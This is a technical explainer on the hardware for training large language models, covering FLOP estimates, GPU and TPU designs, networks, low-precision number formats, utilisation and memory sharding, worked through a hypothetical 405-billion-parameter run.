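# Hardware for training large AI models: chips, memory, networks and the algorithms they allow

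## What a training run does and which machines do it

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Training starts with random weights and improves them a little at a time over trillions of tokens. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

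The calculation is simple and very repetitive, but its size makes it hard. No single chip could finish it in a reasonable time, or even hold the whole model, so engineers spread the work over many chips, which must exchange results every few seconds. The need for this exchange determines much of the design of training hardware.

### One training step

A training run repeats the same step, often around a million times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, divides the step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update.

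In the forward pass, the machine takes a batch of text, usually 4 to 60 million tokens in recent runs, and sends it through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces the probabilities for each next token. The loss measures how wrong these probabilities were by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

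The backward pass works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The machine computes it layer by layer, from the last layer back to the first, using the chain rule of calculus. This calculation needs the activations from the forward pass, so they have to stay in memory until they are used.

An optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient to update the weights. Stochastic gradient descent multiplies each weight's slope by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent slopes and one of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second to set the size of the change.

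The next step uses the new weights, so it cannot start until the update is done. A run consists of about a million of these steps in sequence, and adding chips can only shorten each one.

### Why the work is nearly all matrix multiplication

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design that has replaced most of the rival architectures of a few years ago (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, *How to Scale Your Model*, 2025). A typical transformer layer has seven main weight matrices. Four belong to attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and three belong to a block that processes each token separately.

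Multiplying a matrix of N rows and P columns by one of P rows and M columns takes about 2NPM floating-point operations (FLOP), since each of the NPM combinations needs one multiplication and one addition. In a layer, N is the number of tokens and P times M is the number of weights in the matrix, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight and token. The backward pass needs two products of the same size for each matrix, which adds 4 FLOP. One gives the gradients for the matrix's own weights, and the other gives the gradients for the layer's inputs, which are needed to continue the calculation into the previous layer. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter and token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of How To Scale Your Model, derives this rule of thumb.

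The rule leaves out several operations that are usually small. Normalising the activations takes a number of operations proportional to the width of the layer, while the matrix products grow with the square of the width. Attention also compares tokens with one another, and this computation grows with the square of the text's length. For a model about 8,000 numbers wide, these comparisons, which are also matrix products, match the rest of the work only at around 64,000 tokens of context. Epoch AI points out that the computation needed to update the weights stays constant as the batch grows, while the computation for the two passes increases. Adam needs perhaps a dozen operations per weight, compared with 24 million per weight for the passes over a batch of 4 million tokens.

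Architects settled on this kind of design because modern chips calculate far faster than their memory can supply numbers, and matrix multiplication is one of the few calculations that can keep them busy. Multiplying two square matrices of side n takes about 2n³ operations but moves only about 3n² numbers in and out of memory, so the chip does more arithmetic per number moved as the matrices grow. Adding two lists of numbers takes only one operation for every three numbers moved, however long the lists are.

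### CPUs, GPUs and TPUs

A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every laptop and server, has a modest number of cores, which can each run their own sequence of instructions quickly. The Grace CPU that NVIDIA pairs with its GPUs has 72. According to the *Introduction* to NVIDIA's CUDA programming guide, a CPU can run a few tens of instruction sequences in parallel and uses much of its silicon for caches and flow control. This design suits programs with many branches and unpredictable jumps. Matrix multiplication has neither, so it benefits little from most of this hardware.

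GPUs, which began as graphics chips, run thousands of instruction sequences at once, each more slowly than a CPU would. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs* lists 132 small cores on NVIDIA's H100 and 148 on its successor, the B200. Each core has four matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, and these provide nearly all of the chip's speed. On an H100 they reach 990 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, compared with 66 trillion for the chip's general arithmetic units.

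Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) concentrates its arithmetic in a few large blocks. A TPU v5p has eight matrix units across two cores, while an H100 has 528. Each TPU matrix unit is a systolic array, a square grid of multiply-and-add cells wired directly to their neighbours. The chip loads one weight into each cell and streams the inputs across the grid. On every clock cycle, each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the partial sum from the cell above and passes the result down. Finished sums come out at the edge of the grid, and the chip doesn't write the partial sums to memory along the way.

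Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* lists the grid as 256 by 256 in recent TPUs and 128 by 128 in older ones. A larger grid does more calculations per clock cycle but needs larger matrices to fill it. The same page contrasts the TPU with a GPU that must access registers or shared memory for every calculation. This overstates the difference from current GPUs because it leaves out their matrix units, and the two designs have grown more alike.

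The remaining difference is mostly in how the chips are controlled. A TPU core has a single thread of instructions, and the compiler (the software that translates a program for the chip) has to schedule every memory transfer in advance so that the arrays always have data to work on. A GPU's many cores run independently, and the hardware does more of the scheduling as the program runs. This makes a GPU easier to use for a new kind of task but harder to run at its peak speed. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* reports that H100s and B200s usually reach 80–85% of their claimed peak and TPUs closer to 95%, though the work was done at Google, which makes TPUs. The term "accelerator" covers both kinds of chip.

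### The machine from the inside out

An accelerator's matrix units use a small memory on the chip itself, which holds 128 MB in Google's TPU 8t of 2026. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the chip hold the weights, gradients and activations. Each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 system has 186 GB of HBM. Accelerators are grouped into servers, where a CPU feeds data to a few of them. The GB200 has one Grace CPU for every two GPUs, and a TPU 8t tray holds four TPUs.

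Servers then combine into a scale-up domain, the group of chips connected by the fastest links. In the GB200 NVL72, the domain is a rack of 72 GPUs, and any GPU can reach any other through NVIDIA's NVLink switches. NVIDIA advertises 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, counting both directions; SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 900 GB/s each way.

Google builds much larger domains with simpler wiring. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a "superpod" of 9,600 TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. Each chip has direct links to only six neighbours, so messages to any other chip must pass through chips in between. In a torus of 1,024 chips, a message may need 16 hops.

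The scale-out network joins these domains within a data centre, through ordinary network cards and switches. Each GB200 GPU has one 400 Gbit/s (50 GB/s) card. jianyuh's blog post *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* gives an equivalent figure of 3.6 TB/s leaving a rack of 72 GPUs. Google's equivalent, the Virgo network, joins 134,000 TPUs with 47 petabits per second in total, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about 44 GB/s per chip, close to the GB200's 50 GB/s.

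The outermost layer of the network is the optical fibre between sites. Its capacity depends on how much fibre an operator rents or lays. If 8,192 GPUs shared a hypothetical 10 Tbit/s link, each would get 0.15 GB/s.

The table compares the GB200 with Vera Rubin, the next generation, which NVIDIA is now bringing into full production. Vera Rubin's HBM and NVLink figures come from CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, and its CPU memory and scale-out network figures come from Hashrate Index. Network figures are for one direction.

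| Link | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, per GPU | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| CPU memory, per CPU | 0.5 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Scale-up domain, per GPU | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Scale-out network, per GPU | 0.05 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s |
| Between sites, per GPU (10 Tbit/s shared by 8,192) | 0.00015 TB/s | 0.00015 TB/s |

On the GB200, a GPU receives data from another GPU in its rack about nine times more slowly than from its own HBM, and data from outside the rack about 160 times more slowly. On Vera Rubin, the figure for data from outside the rack is about 110.

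### A worked example

The example throughout is a hypothetical run that trains a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model is dense, meaning every parameter takes part in processing every token. It trains on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run needs 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The machine has 8,192 GB200 GPUs, about 114 racks' worth, with an assumed peak of 2.5 PFLOP/s each in BF16 (a PFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). Real runs don't sustain this peak, so the example assumes a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 40%, which means that the FLOP the model requires, divided by the time taken, equal 40% of the chips' peak rate. The machine then delivers 8.2 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second. One step needs 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it takes about 4.75 seconds.

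At 16 million tokens a step, the run takes 975,000 steps, which last 54 days and use 10.5 million GPU-hours. The whole machine processes about 3.4 million tokens per second, a rate called training throughput. Meta trained the real model in 2024 on H100s, so the example's timings are illustrative.

### Waiting for the slowest chip

Large runs are normally synchronous. Each group of chips computes a gradient from its share of the batch, and the chips update their weights only after the machine has summed the gradients from all the groups. This keeps every copy of the model identical and gives the same result as if one enormous chip had processed the whole batch. But the sum is incomplete until the last gradient arrives, so if one GPU out of 8,192 takes 5.5 seconds to process its share instead of 4.75, the step takes 5.5 seconds for all of them.

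*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined traces of real training jobs and simulated how long each job would have taken if its unusually slow operations had taken the normal time. Slow workers, or stragglers, had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. In the worked example, a 10% slowdown would add more than five days and about a million GPU-hours.

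The study found no positive correlation between the size of a job and its slowdown, and it traced the delays more often to slow calculation than to slow communication. If stalls were random, larger jobs should slow down more. For example, if each of 8,192 GPUs had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of stalling during a step, 56% of all steps would contain a stall. Random stalls spread over many chips therefore seem a poor explanation for most of the loss, which is encouraging, because engineers can look for a systematic cause and fix it.

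### Adding more chips

Suppose the planners of the example run double the machine to 16,384 GPUs, aiming to finish in 27 days. If they keep the batch at 16 million tokens, each GPU's share falls from about 1,950 tokens to about 980. Using more chips for a fixed amount of work is called strong scaling. Ideally the step time would halve, but the gradient has one number for every weight no matter how few tokens went into it, so the amount of data to exchange does not shrink with the calculation. At some point the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic that can run at the same time, and the GPUs have to wait.

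*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) measured the effect on a small scale. With the batch fixed at 32 text sequences, going from 2 servers to 32 cut MFU from 40% to under 15%, so sixteen times the hardware gave less than six times the throughput. A large run would use a much bigger batch and hit the problem only with many more servers. But the paper also found that utilisation fell by more than 30% when 7- and 70-billion-parameter models went from 512 to 2,048 GPUs.

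The alternative is weak scaling, which keeps the work per chip fixed. When the number of GPUs doubles, the batch doubles too, to 32 million tokens, so each GPU is as busy as before and the run needs half as many steps to get through its tokens. Throughput holds up much better, but past a certain batch size, a step on a larger batch improves the model hardly more than a step on a smaller one, and the extra tokens are largely wasted.

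### What limits throughput

A training step involves arithmetic in the matrix units, transfers between HBM and the chip, and communication between chips. Accelerators can usually do all three at once. The step takes at least as long as the slowest of the three, if they overlap perfectly, and at most as long as their sum, if they don't overlap at all. Planners mostly use the lower bound, as How To Scale Your Model recommends, because good software comes close to it. The slowest of the three then limits throughput, and speeding up either of the others gains almost nothing. Memory capacity is also a limit, since a step that does not fit in memory cannot run at all.

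In the worked example, the arithmetic would take 1.9 of the 4.75 seconds at peak speed. The other 2.85 seconds come from matrix units running below their peak, waits for HBM, communication that does not overlap with calculation, and stragglers. A GPU with twice the peak arithmetic speed but the same memory and network would cut the 1.9 seconds to 0.95. It would shorten the other 2.85 seconds only where slow arithmetic was the cause.

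## Estimating how long the run takes on a given chip

The worked example's estimate of 54 days depends on an assumed chip speed and utilisation. Both are easy to get wrong, because chipmakers publish several peak speeds for the same chip, and the highest can be more than ten times the one that applies to a given run. The amount of computation is easier to estimate.

### From parameters and tokens to days

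At 6 FLOP per parameter and token, a run with N parameters and D training tokens takes 6ND FLOP, which is 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the example. The time follows by division:

time = 6ND ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU)

For the example's 8,192 GPUs, each running at 2.5 PFLOP/s peak with 40% MFU, the formula gives a run time of 54 days. Replacing D with the 16 million tokens in one batch gives a step time of 4.75 seconds.

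The run would take 61 days at an MFU of 35% and 48 days at 45%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38–43% for Meta's real 405-billion-parameter model on H100s, so 40% is a reasonable guess for a model of this size, though MFU may differ on another chip.

The 6ND rule leaves out the multiplications that compare tokens in attention. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide. If the software skips comparisons with later tokens, which a language model does not use, attention adds about 4%, or two days, to the estimate for texts of 8,192 tokens. For texts of 131,072 tokens it would add about 67%, so a planner would have to count it separately.

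For mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, N counts only the active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. In these models, many parallel blocks, called experts, replace the block that processes each token separately, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the example's total. Using all 671 billion parameters would overstate the work by a factor of 18. The inactive experts still take up memory, and sending tokens to experts creates network traffic, so MoE runs often have a lower MFU than dense ones.

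### When a chip waits for its memory

A matrix unit can only work on numbers that have arrived from HBM. The roofline model estimates whether arithmetic or memory limits an operation's speed. It compares the operation's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves, with the same ratio for the chip. A GB200 GPU can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and move 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so its ratio is about 312 FLOP per byte. An operation with a lower intensity is memory-bound, so HBM bandwidth limits its speed, while one with a higher intensity is compute-bound and can in principle run at the chip's peak. The model gets its name from the graph of maximum speed against intensity, which rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like the edge of a roof.

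For a matrix multiplication, the intensity depends mostly on the number of tokens. Suppose B tokens pass through a weight matrix of D rows and F columns, with every number in BF16, which takes two bytes. The product needs 2BDF FLOP. The chip reads the inputs and weights and writes the outputs, which comes to 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. The intensity is therefore BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF), which is close to B when B is much smaller than D and F.

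The table shows this calculation on a GB200 for a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix, which is as wide as the example model's layers.

| | 64 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP |
| Data moved | 541 MB | 805 MB |
| Intensity | 64 FLOP per byte | 2,731 FLOP per byte |
| Arithmetic time at peak | 14 µs | 880 µs |
| Memory time | 68 µs | 101 µs |
| Limit | Memory | Arithmetic |

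With 64 tokens, the chip spends nearly all its time fetching 537 MB of weights, and the matrix units can reach at most 20% of their peak. With 4,096 tokens, it still fetches the weights only once and does 64 times as much arithmetic, but the multiplication takes only 13 times as long. The limit shifts from memory to arithmetic at about 325 tokens. How To Scale Your Model puts this point at 298 for an H100 and 240 for the older TPU v5e.

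This count assumes that each number crosses from HBM once. Large matrices don't fit in on-chip memory, so the chip cuts them into tiles and may fetch the same numbers several times. For square tiles of side b, the intensity is about b/2 FLOP per byte. Tiles of side 256 would give only 128, which is too low for a GB200 unless the chip's caches supply many of the repeated reads. Much of the work of writing fast matrix code is choosing the tiles and the order in which the chip processes them.

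Training is usually well within the compute-bound range. The threshold applies to the number of tokens each copy of the weights processes at once. If the example run kept 64 copies of the model, each would process 250,000 tokens per step, and even small portions of that would contain thousands.

Other parts of the step stay memory-bound however large the batch is. A dot product of two long lists has an intensity of about 0.5, and normalisation and the Adam update also do little arithmetic per byte. More HBM bandwidth speeds up these operations, but faster matrix units don't. Software that merges several operations also helps, because the chip then reads the data from HBM and writes it back only once.

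### The chips on offer

The table gives dense peak speeds in PFLOP/s, which assume that the chip performs every multiplication, including those by zero. Link speeds are for one direction within the scale-up domain.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit | HBM | HBM bandwidth | Links | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | Shipping |
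| NVIDIA GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | Shipping |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | Shipping |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s | Shipping |
| Google TPU Ironwood | 2.3 | 4.6 | none | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | Generally available |
| Google TPU 8t | not given | not given | 12.6 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | "Coming soon" |
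| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.54 TB/s | Shipping |
| AWS Trainium3 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 1.28 TB/s | Shipping |

The Rubin row follows NVIDIA's current product page, which lists lower bandwidths than the 22 TB/s for HBM and 1.8 TB/s for NVLink given in earlier reports and in the blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72*. NVIDIA's engineers also gave the higher NVLink figure in a talk covered by ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If a plan depends on the difference, it is better to wait for measurements. The Ironwood figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The TPU 8t's link speed of 19.2 Tbit/s comes from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. We take it as the total for both directions because it is twice Ironwood's figure.

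Rubin is already selling in volume. It brought NVIDIA $20 billion in a single quarter, about a sixth of the company's revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

The TPU 8t's release date is less clear. In April 2026 Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, promised in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the chip would be generally available "later this year", and heise online expected working systems in the same period. But in mid-November, Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* still listed the chip as "coming soon", the same status as on Google's product page. Google may already be using the chip internally, but outside customers can't yet plan a run on it.

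If every chip reached 40% MFU in BF16, the example run on 8,192 chips would take 135 days with H100s, 58 with Ironwood, 54 with GB200, GB300 or MI355X, and 33 with Rubin. Trainium3 would take about 200 days because most of its speed is in 8-bit arithmetic. The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 here because its extra speed is all in 4-bit formats.

### Number formats from 16 bits to 4

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its precision. BF16 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. Its exponent gives it the same wide range as the standard 32-bit format, so it can represent very small gradients. Its precision is poor, so adding 0.003 to 1 in BF16 gives 1. Training software therefore usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights for the optimiser to update, so that many small changes can add up.

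FP8 comes in two common versions. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and its largest value is 448. E5M2 has one fewer fraction bit and one more exponent bit, which raises the largest value to 57,344. Both ranges are narrow enough that software has to multiply each group of numbers by a scale factor before converting it to FP8, and divide by that factor afterwards.

With 4 bits, there is almost nothing left to work with. The usual format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. It works only if each small block of numbers has its own scale factor, and the two main formats differ in how they choose it:

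- MXFP4, an industry standard, gives each block of 32 numbers a scale that must be a power of two.
- NVFP4, from NVIDIA, uses blocks of 16 and an FP8 scale, which can take values between the powers of two. A further 32-bit factor covers the whole matrix.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 7. MXFP4 can use a scale of 1, which reduces 7 to 6, or a scale of 2, which turns it into 3.5. The format can't represent 3.5, so it rounds to 3 or 4, which becomes 6 or 8 when multiplied by the scale. The error is 1 in every case. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.125, which turns the 7 into 6.75 after rounding and rescaling. The finer scales take little extra memory, since NVFP4 uses about 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 uses 4.25.

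Smaller formats save time because each number takes less time to move and the circuits that multiply it are much smaller. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits, which is 8 in BF16 and 2 in the 4-bit format, so a designer can fit many more 4-bit multipliers into the same area. Because data movement and arithmetic both speed up, the number of tokens at which a multiplication becomes compute-bound can stay about the same. On a GB200 it is about 312 in both formats, if inputs, weights and outputs all shrink. On Rubin it rises from about 210 in BF16 to 460 in 4 bits, because NVIDIA increased 4-bit arithmetic speed much more than memory bandwidth.

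### What 4-bit training costs in accuracy

Rounding adds noise to every product, so a planner needs to know how much worse this makes the finished model. Published experiments measure the effect by training the same model twice, once in the smaller format and once in a larger one, and comparing the losses.

| Experiment | Format | Parameters | Tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | FP8 | about 16 and 230 billion (MoE) | about 1 trillion | under 0.25% against BF16 |
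| NVIDIA | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% near the end, against FP8 |
| NVIDIA | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | about 1.5% against BF16 |
| NVIDIA | MXFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | about 2.5% against BF16 |

DeepSeek's figures come from its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the company then trained its 671-billion-parameter model in FP8. A gap of 0.25% is small enough that FP8 now looks safe for most of the matrix products.

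The 4-bit results, from NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), are harder to judge. The 4-bit version of the 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the FP8 version scored 62.62%. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, the MXFP4 run needed 36% more tokens to match the loss of the NVFP4 run, even though the gap in loss was only about one percentage point. So a small difference in loss can take much more training to make up.

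The NVFP4 recipe also needed several precautions. The engineers kept about 16% of the 12-billion-parameter model's linear layers in BF16, along with attention's comparisons between tokens. They rounded gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that make the error average zero, because ordinary rounding would push many small values the same way. They mixed the numbers within each block before some matrix multiplications to spread out extreme values that would otherwise dominate the scale factor. Switching the last 18% of the run to BF16 cut the loss gap from 1.5% to 0.5%.

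Chmiel and colleagues (*FP4 All the Way*, 2025) got a similar result on a smaller scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with weights, activations and gradients in 4 bits. After a short final phase in higher precision, it matched a BF16 model on benchmarks.

The example run would gain less from NVFP4 than the chip's peak speed suggests. The GB200 is four times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, which would cut the arithmetic from 1.9 seconds a step to less than 0.5. If the other 2.85 seconds stayed the same, the step would take 3.3 seconds and the run about 37 days. If closing the loss gap then took 36% more tokens, the run would take 51 days, and nearly all the time saved would be lost. The 36% figure comes from a much smaller model and may not hold for a 405-billion-parameter one. Still, it is a good reason to test 4-bit training on a smaller version of the model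 first, and to plan a final stage in BF16.

### How much recent growth comes from lower precision

From the H100 to Rubin, peak speed in BF16 rose fourfold. Over the same two generations, the peak in the fastest format suitable for training rose almost eighteenfold, from 2 PFLOP/s in FP8 to 35 in NVFP4. Measured in doublings, roughly half of that growth therefore came from chips getting faster at the same precision, and the other half from moving to lower-precision formats. The latest generation's gains are even more concentrated in the low-precision formats. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in BF16 and 3.5 times as fast in FP8 and in 4 bits.

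The choice of number format explains some of the makers' most striking comparisons. NVIDIA projects that Rubin will train a 10-trillion-parameter MoE model with a quarter of the GPUs that a GB200 system would need. That factor of four is much closer to the ratio of the chips' 4-bit speeds than to the ratio of their BF16 speeds, which is 1.6, so a team that stays with BF16 shouldn't expect it. *Vera Rubin NVL72* presents the hypothesis that most existing workloads will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on a GB300, partly because Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors. This estimate fits the BF16 figures better than NVIDIA's projection does.

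Google's comparison has the same problem. Vahdat says a TPU 8t pod has "nearly 3x" the compute of an Ironwood pod, at 121 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP is 1,000 PFLOP). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists 42.5 exaFLOP/s for the Ironwood pod, which makes the ratio 2.8. But the TPU 8t figure is for FP4 and the Ironwood figure is for FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi say FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix units. If they mean double the FP8 speed, the TPU 8t pod is only about 1.4 times as fast as the Ironwood pod in FP8.

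The low-precision speeds are still real. A 4-bit multiplication that works is as useful as a 16-bit one, and smaller formats have contributed to progress. But there is little room left to shrink them. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and a third would leave 2 bits, which can represent at most four values.

### Utilisation and misleading peaks

The numerator of MFU is the arithmetic the model requires, which is 6ND plus attention for long texts. Many runs save memory by discarding activations and repeating the forward pass to recover them, and MFU does not count this extra arithmetic. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The chips in the example would then perform arithmetic at 53% of their peak, but the MFU would still be 40%. The MFU is more useful for planning because the repeated work does not train the model any faster.

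The denominator, the chips' peak speed, is easier to get wrong. Many specification sheets give the peak with structured sparsity, which applies only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, so that the chip can skip them. NVIDIA's sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16 with sparsity, twice the dense peak. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so it doesn't get this speedup.

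Rubin's headline figure of 50 PFLOP/s assumes sparsity and 4-bit numbers, and NVIDIA lists it for inference, which means running a finished model. The figure has some use there because users can switch sparsity on with a software setting. For BF16 training, the peak is 4 PFLOP/s. With 8,192 Rubin GPUs at 40% MFU, the formula above gives 2.7 days for the example run using the 50 PFLOP/s figure, but 33 days using the BF16 peak.

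Comparisons between makers can go wrong in the same way. Tom's Hardware compares Google's TPU 8i Max, an inference chip with about 20 PFLOP/s in FP4, with NVIDIA's Rubin at 50. NVIDIA's dense figure for Rubin is 35, which reduces its lead from 2.5 times to about 1.7.

Even when MFU is calculated honestly, it is ambiguous for a run that mixes number formats. A run that uses NVFP4 for most matrix products and BF16 for the rest has no single peak throughput. Its MFU may be very low when measured against the 4-bit peak, even though it processes tokens faster than a BF16 run with a high MFU. Tokens per second per chip is a safer basis for comparing runs that train the same model to the same final loss. The example run processes about 410 tokens per second per chip.

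### Choosing between GPUs and TPUs

Ironwood and the GB200 are close in BF16. Ironwood's peak is 8% lower than the GB200's, but How To Scale Your Model reports that TPUs reach 95% of their peak and GPUs 80–85%. At those rates, Ironwood would deliver about 2.2 PFLOP/s and the GB200 2.0 to 2.1. Rubin is much faster than both. In FP4, the TPU 8t's 12.6 PFLOP/s is between the GB200's and the GB300's throughput, and about a third of Rubin's.

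Peak speed matters less if other operations slow the chip down, and Google seems to have designed the TPU 8t with this in mind. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a larger share of general arithmetic units, which lets the chip convert numbers to smaller formats and normalise them at the same time as it computes the matrix products. That should help, since these small operations take up a larger share of the step as the matrix units get faster. ServeTheHome also reports that not all functions can use FP4, so performance in mixed formats matters more than the peak figure.

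The TPU's clearest advantage is the size of its scale-up domain, which gives planners more freedom in how they divide a model among chips. All 8,192 chips in the example would fit in one Ironwood pod of 9,216, while the GB200 version needs about 114 racks joined by a network 18 times slower than NVLink. But each Ironwood chip has slower links than a GB200, and data may need many hops to cross the pod, so the TPU isn't necessarily better for every model.

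GPUs have the advantage in software. Most researchers write models in PyTorch, and many of the fastest published routines are written for NVIDIA's CUDA. TPUs have long worked best with JAX, Google's library. The gap is shrinking because Google now offers TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch code on TPUs without a new programming interface. But custom CUDA routines still need rewriting, and each Ironwood chip appears to the software as two devices with 96 GB of memory each, so a program tuned for one large memory has to account for the split. For a team with a working GPU program, moving to TPUs could take weeks of engineering. A team that starts from scratch or already uses JAX would lose much less time.

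GPUs are also available from more suppliers. Almost every large cloud company rents NVIDIA's chips, and server makers sell them. TPUs come only from Google, though Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 customers and says that some can now install them in their own data centres. Google itself does not rely on TPUs alone and is one of the first customers for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin. For a run that has to start now, the practical choice is between Ironwood and whichever NVIDIA generation a supplier can deliver in the right quantity. A buyer would learn more from a short trial of the actual model on each than from the table of peak figures.

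## Fitting the run in high-bandwidth memory

The example model's weights take 810 GB in BF16, which is more than four GB200 GPUs can hold. Training needs about eight times that much memory before any text passes through the model.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Mixed-precision training with Adam, the usual method, does the matrix multiplications in BF16 and the weight updates in FP32, the standard 32-bit format. It stores five numbers for every parameter.

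| Number | Format | Bytes per parameter | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | BF16 | 2 | 810 GB |
| Gradient | BF16 | 2 | 810 GB |
| Master copy of the weight | FP32 | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Average of recent gradients | FP32 | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Average of their squares | FP32 | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Total | | 16 | 6,480 GB |

The three FP32 numbers are the optimiser state, and they take up three quarters of the total. The count comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), which used it to explain why a model with 1.5 billion parameters would not train on a 32 GB GPU. The weights took only 3 GB, but the five numbers together took 24 GB, and activations needed more than the remaining 8 GB.

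Other counts range from 10 to 20 bytes per parameter. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, gets 10 by leaving out the gradients and the master copy. Fujii, Watanabe and Yokota (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator*, count 18 because they keep gradients in FP32, as Meta did for Llama 3. Hugging Face gets 20 by keeping both 16-bit and FP32 gradients. The example assumes 16, and FP32 gradients would add 0.8 TB. Training in 4 bits changes the total little, because the optimiser state usually stays in FP32.

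The 8,192 GPUs in the example have 1.5 PB of HBM in total, over 200 times the 6.5 TB that one copy of the model needs. But data parallelism keeps many copies. If 64 GPUs share each copy, the machine stores 128 copies and each GPU needs 101 GB.

### ZeRO and fully sharded data parallelism

In plain data parallelism, the 128 GPUs that hold the same part of the model receive the same summed gradients and make the same update. Rajbhandari and colleagues' ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) divides this duplicated work and memory among them. It splits an all-reduce into two steps. A reduce-scatter sums the numbers across all chips and gives each chip one share of the result. An all-gather then gives every chip all the shares.

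ZeRO has three stages, each of which divides one more item:

1. Each GPU keeps all the weights and gradients for its part of the model but only 1/128 of the optimiser state. After the backward pass, a reduce-scatter gives it the summed gradients for that 1/128. It updates those weights and fetches the rest from the other 127 GPUs with an all-gather.
2. Each GPU also keeps only 1/128 of the gradients. As soon as the backward pass finishes a layer, the GPUs sum that layer's gradients, and each one frees the memory of the shares it doesn't need.
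3. Each GPU keeps only 1/128 of the weights as well. Before computing a layer, it fetches the missing weights, and afterwards it discards them. It fetches them again for the backward pass. PyTorch's version is called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP).

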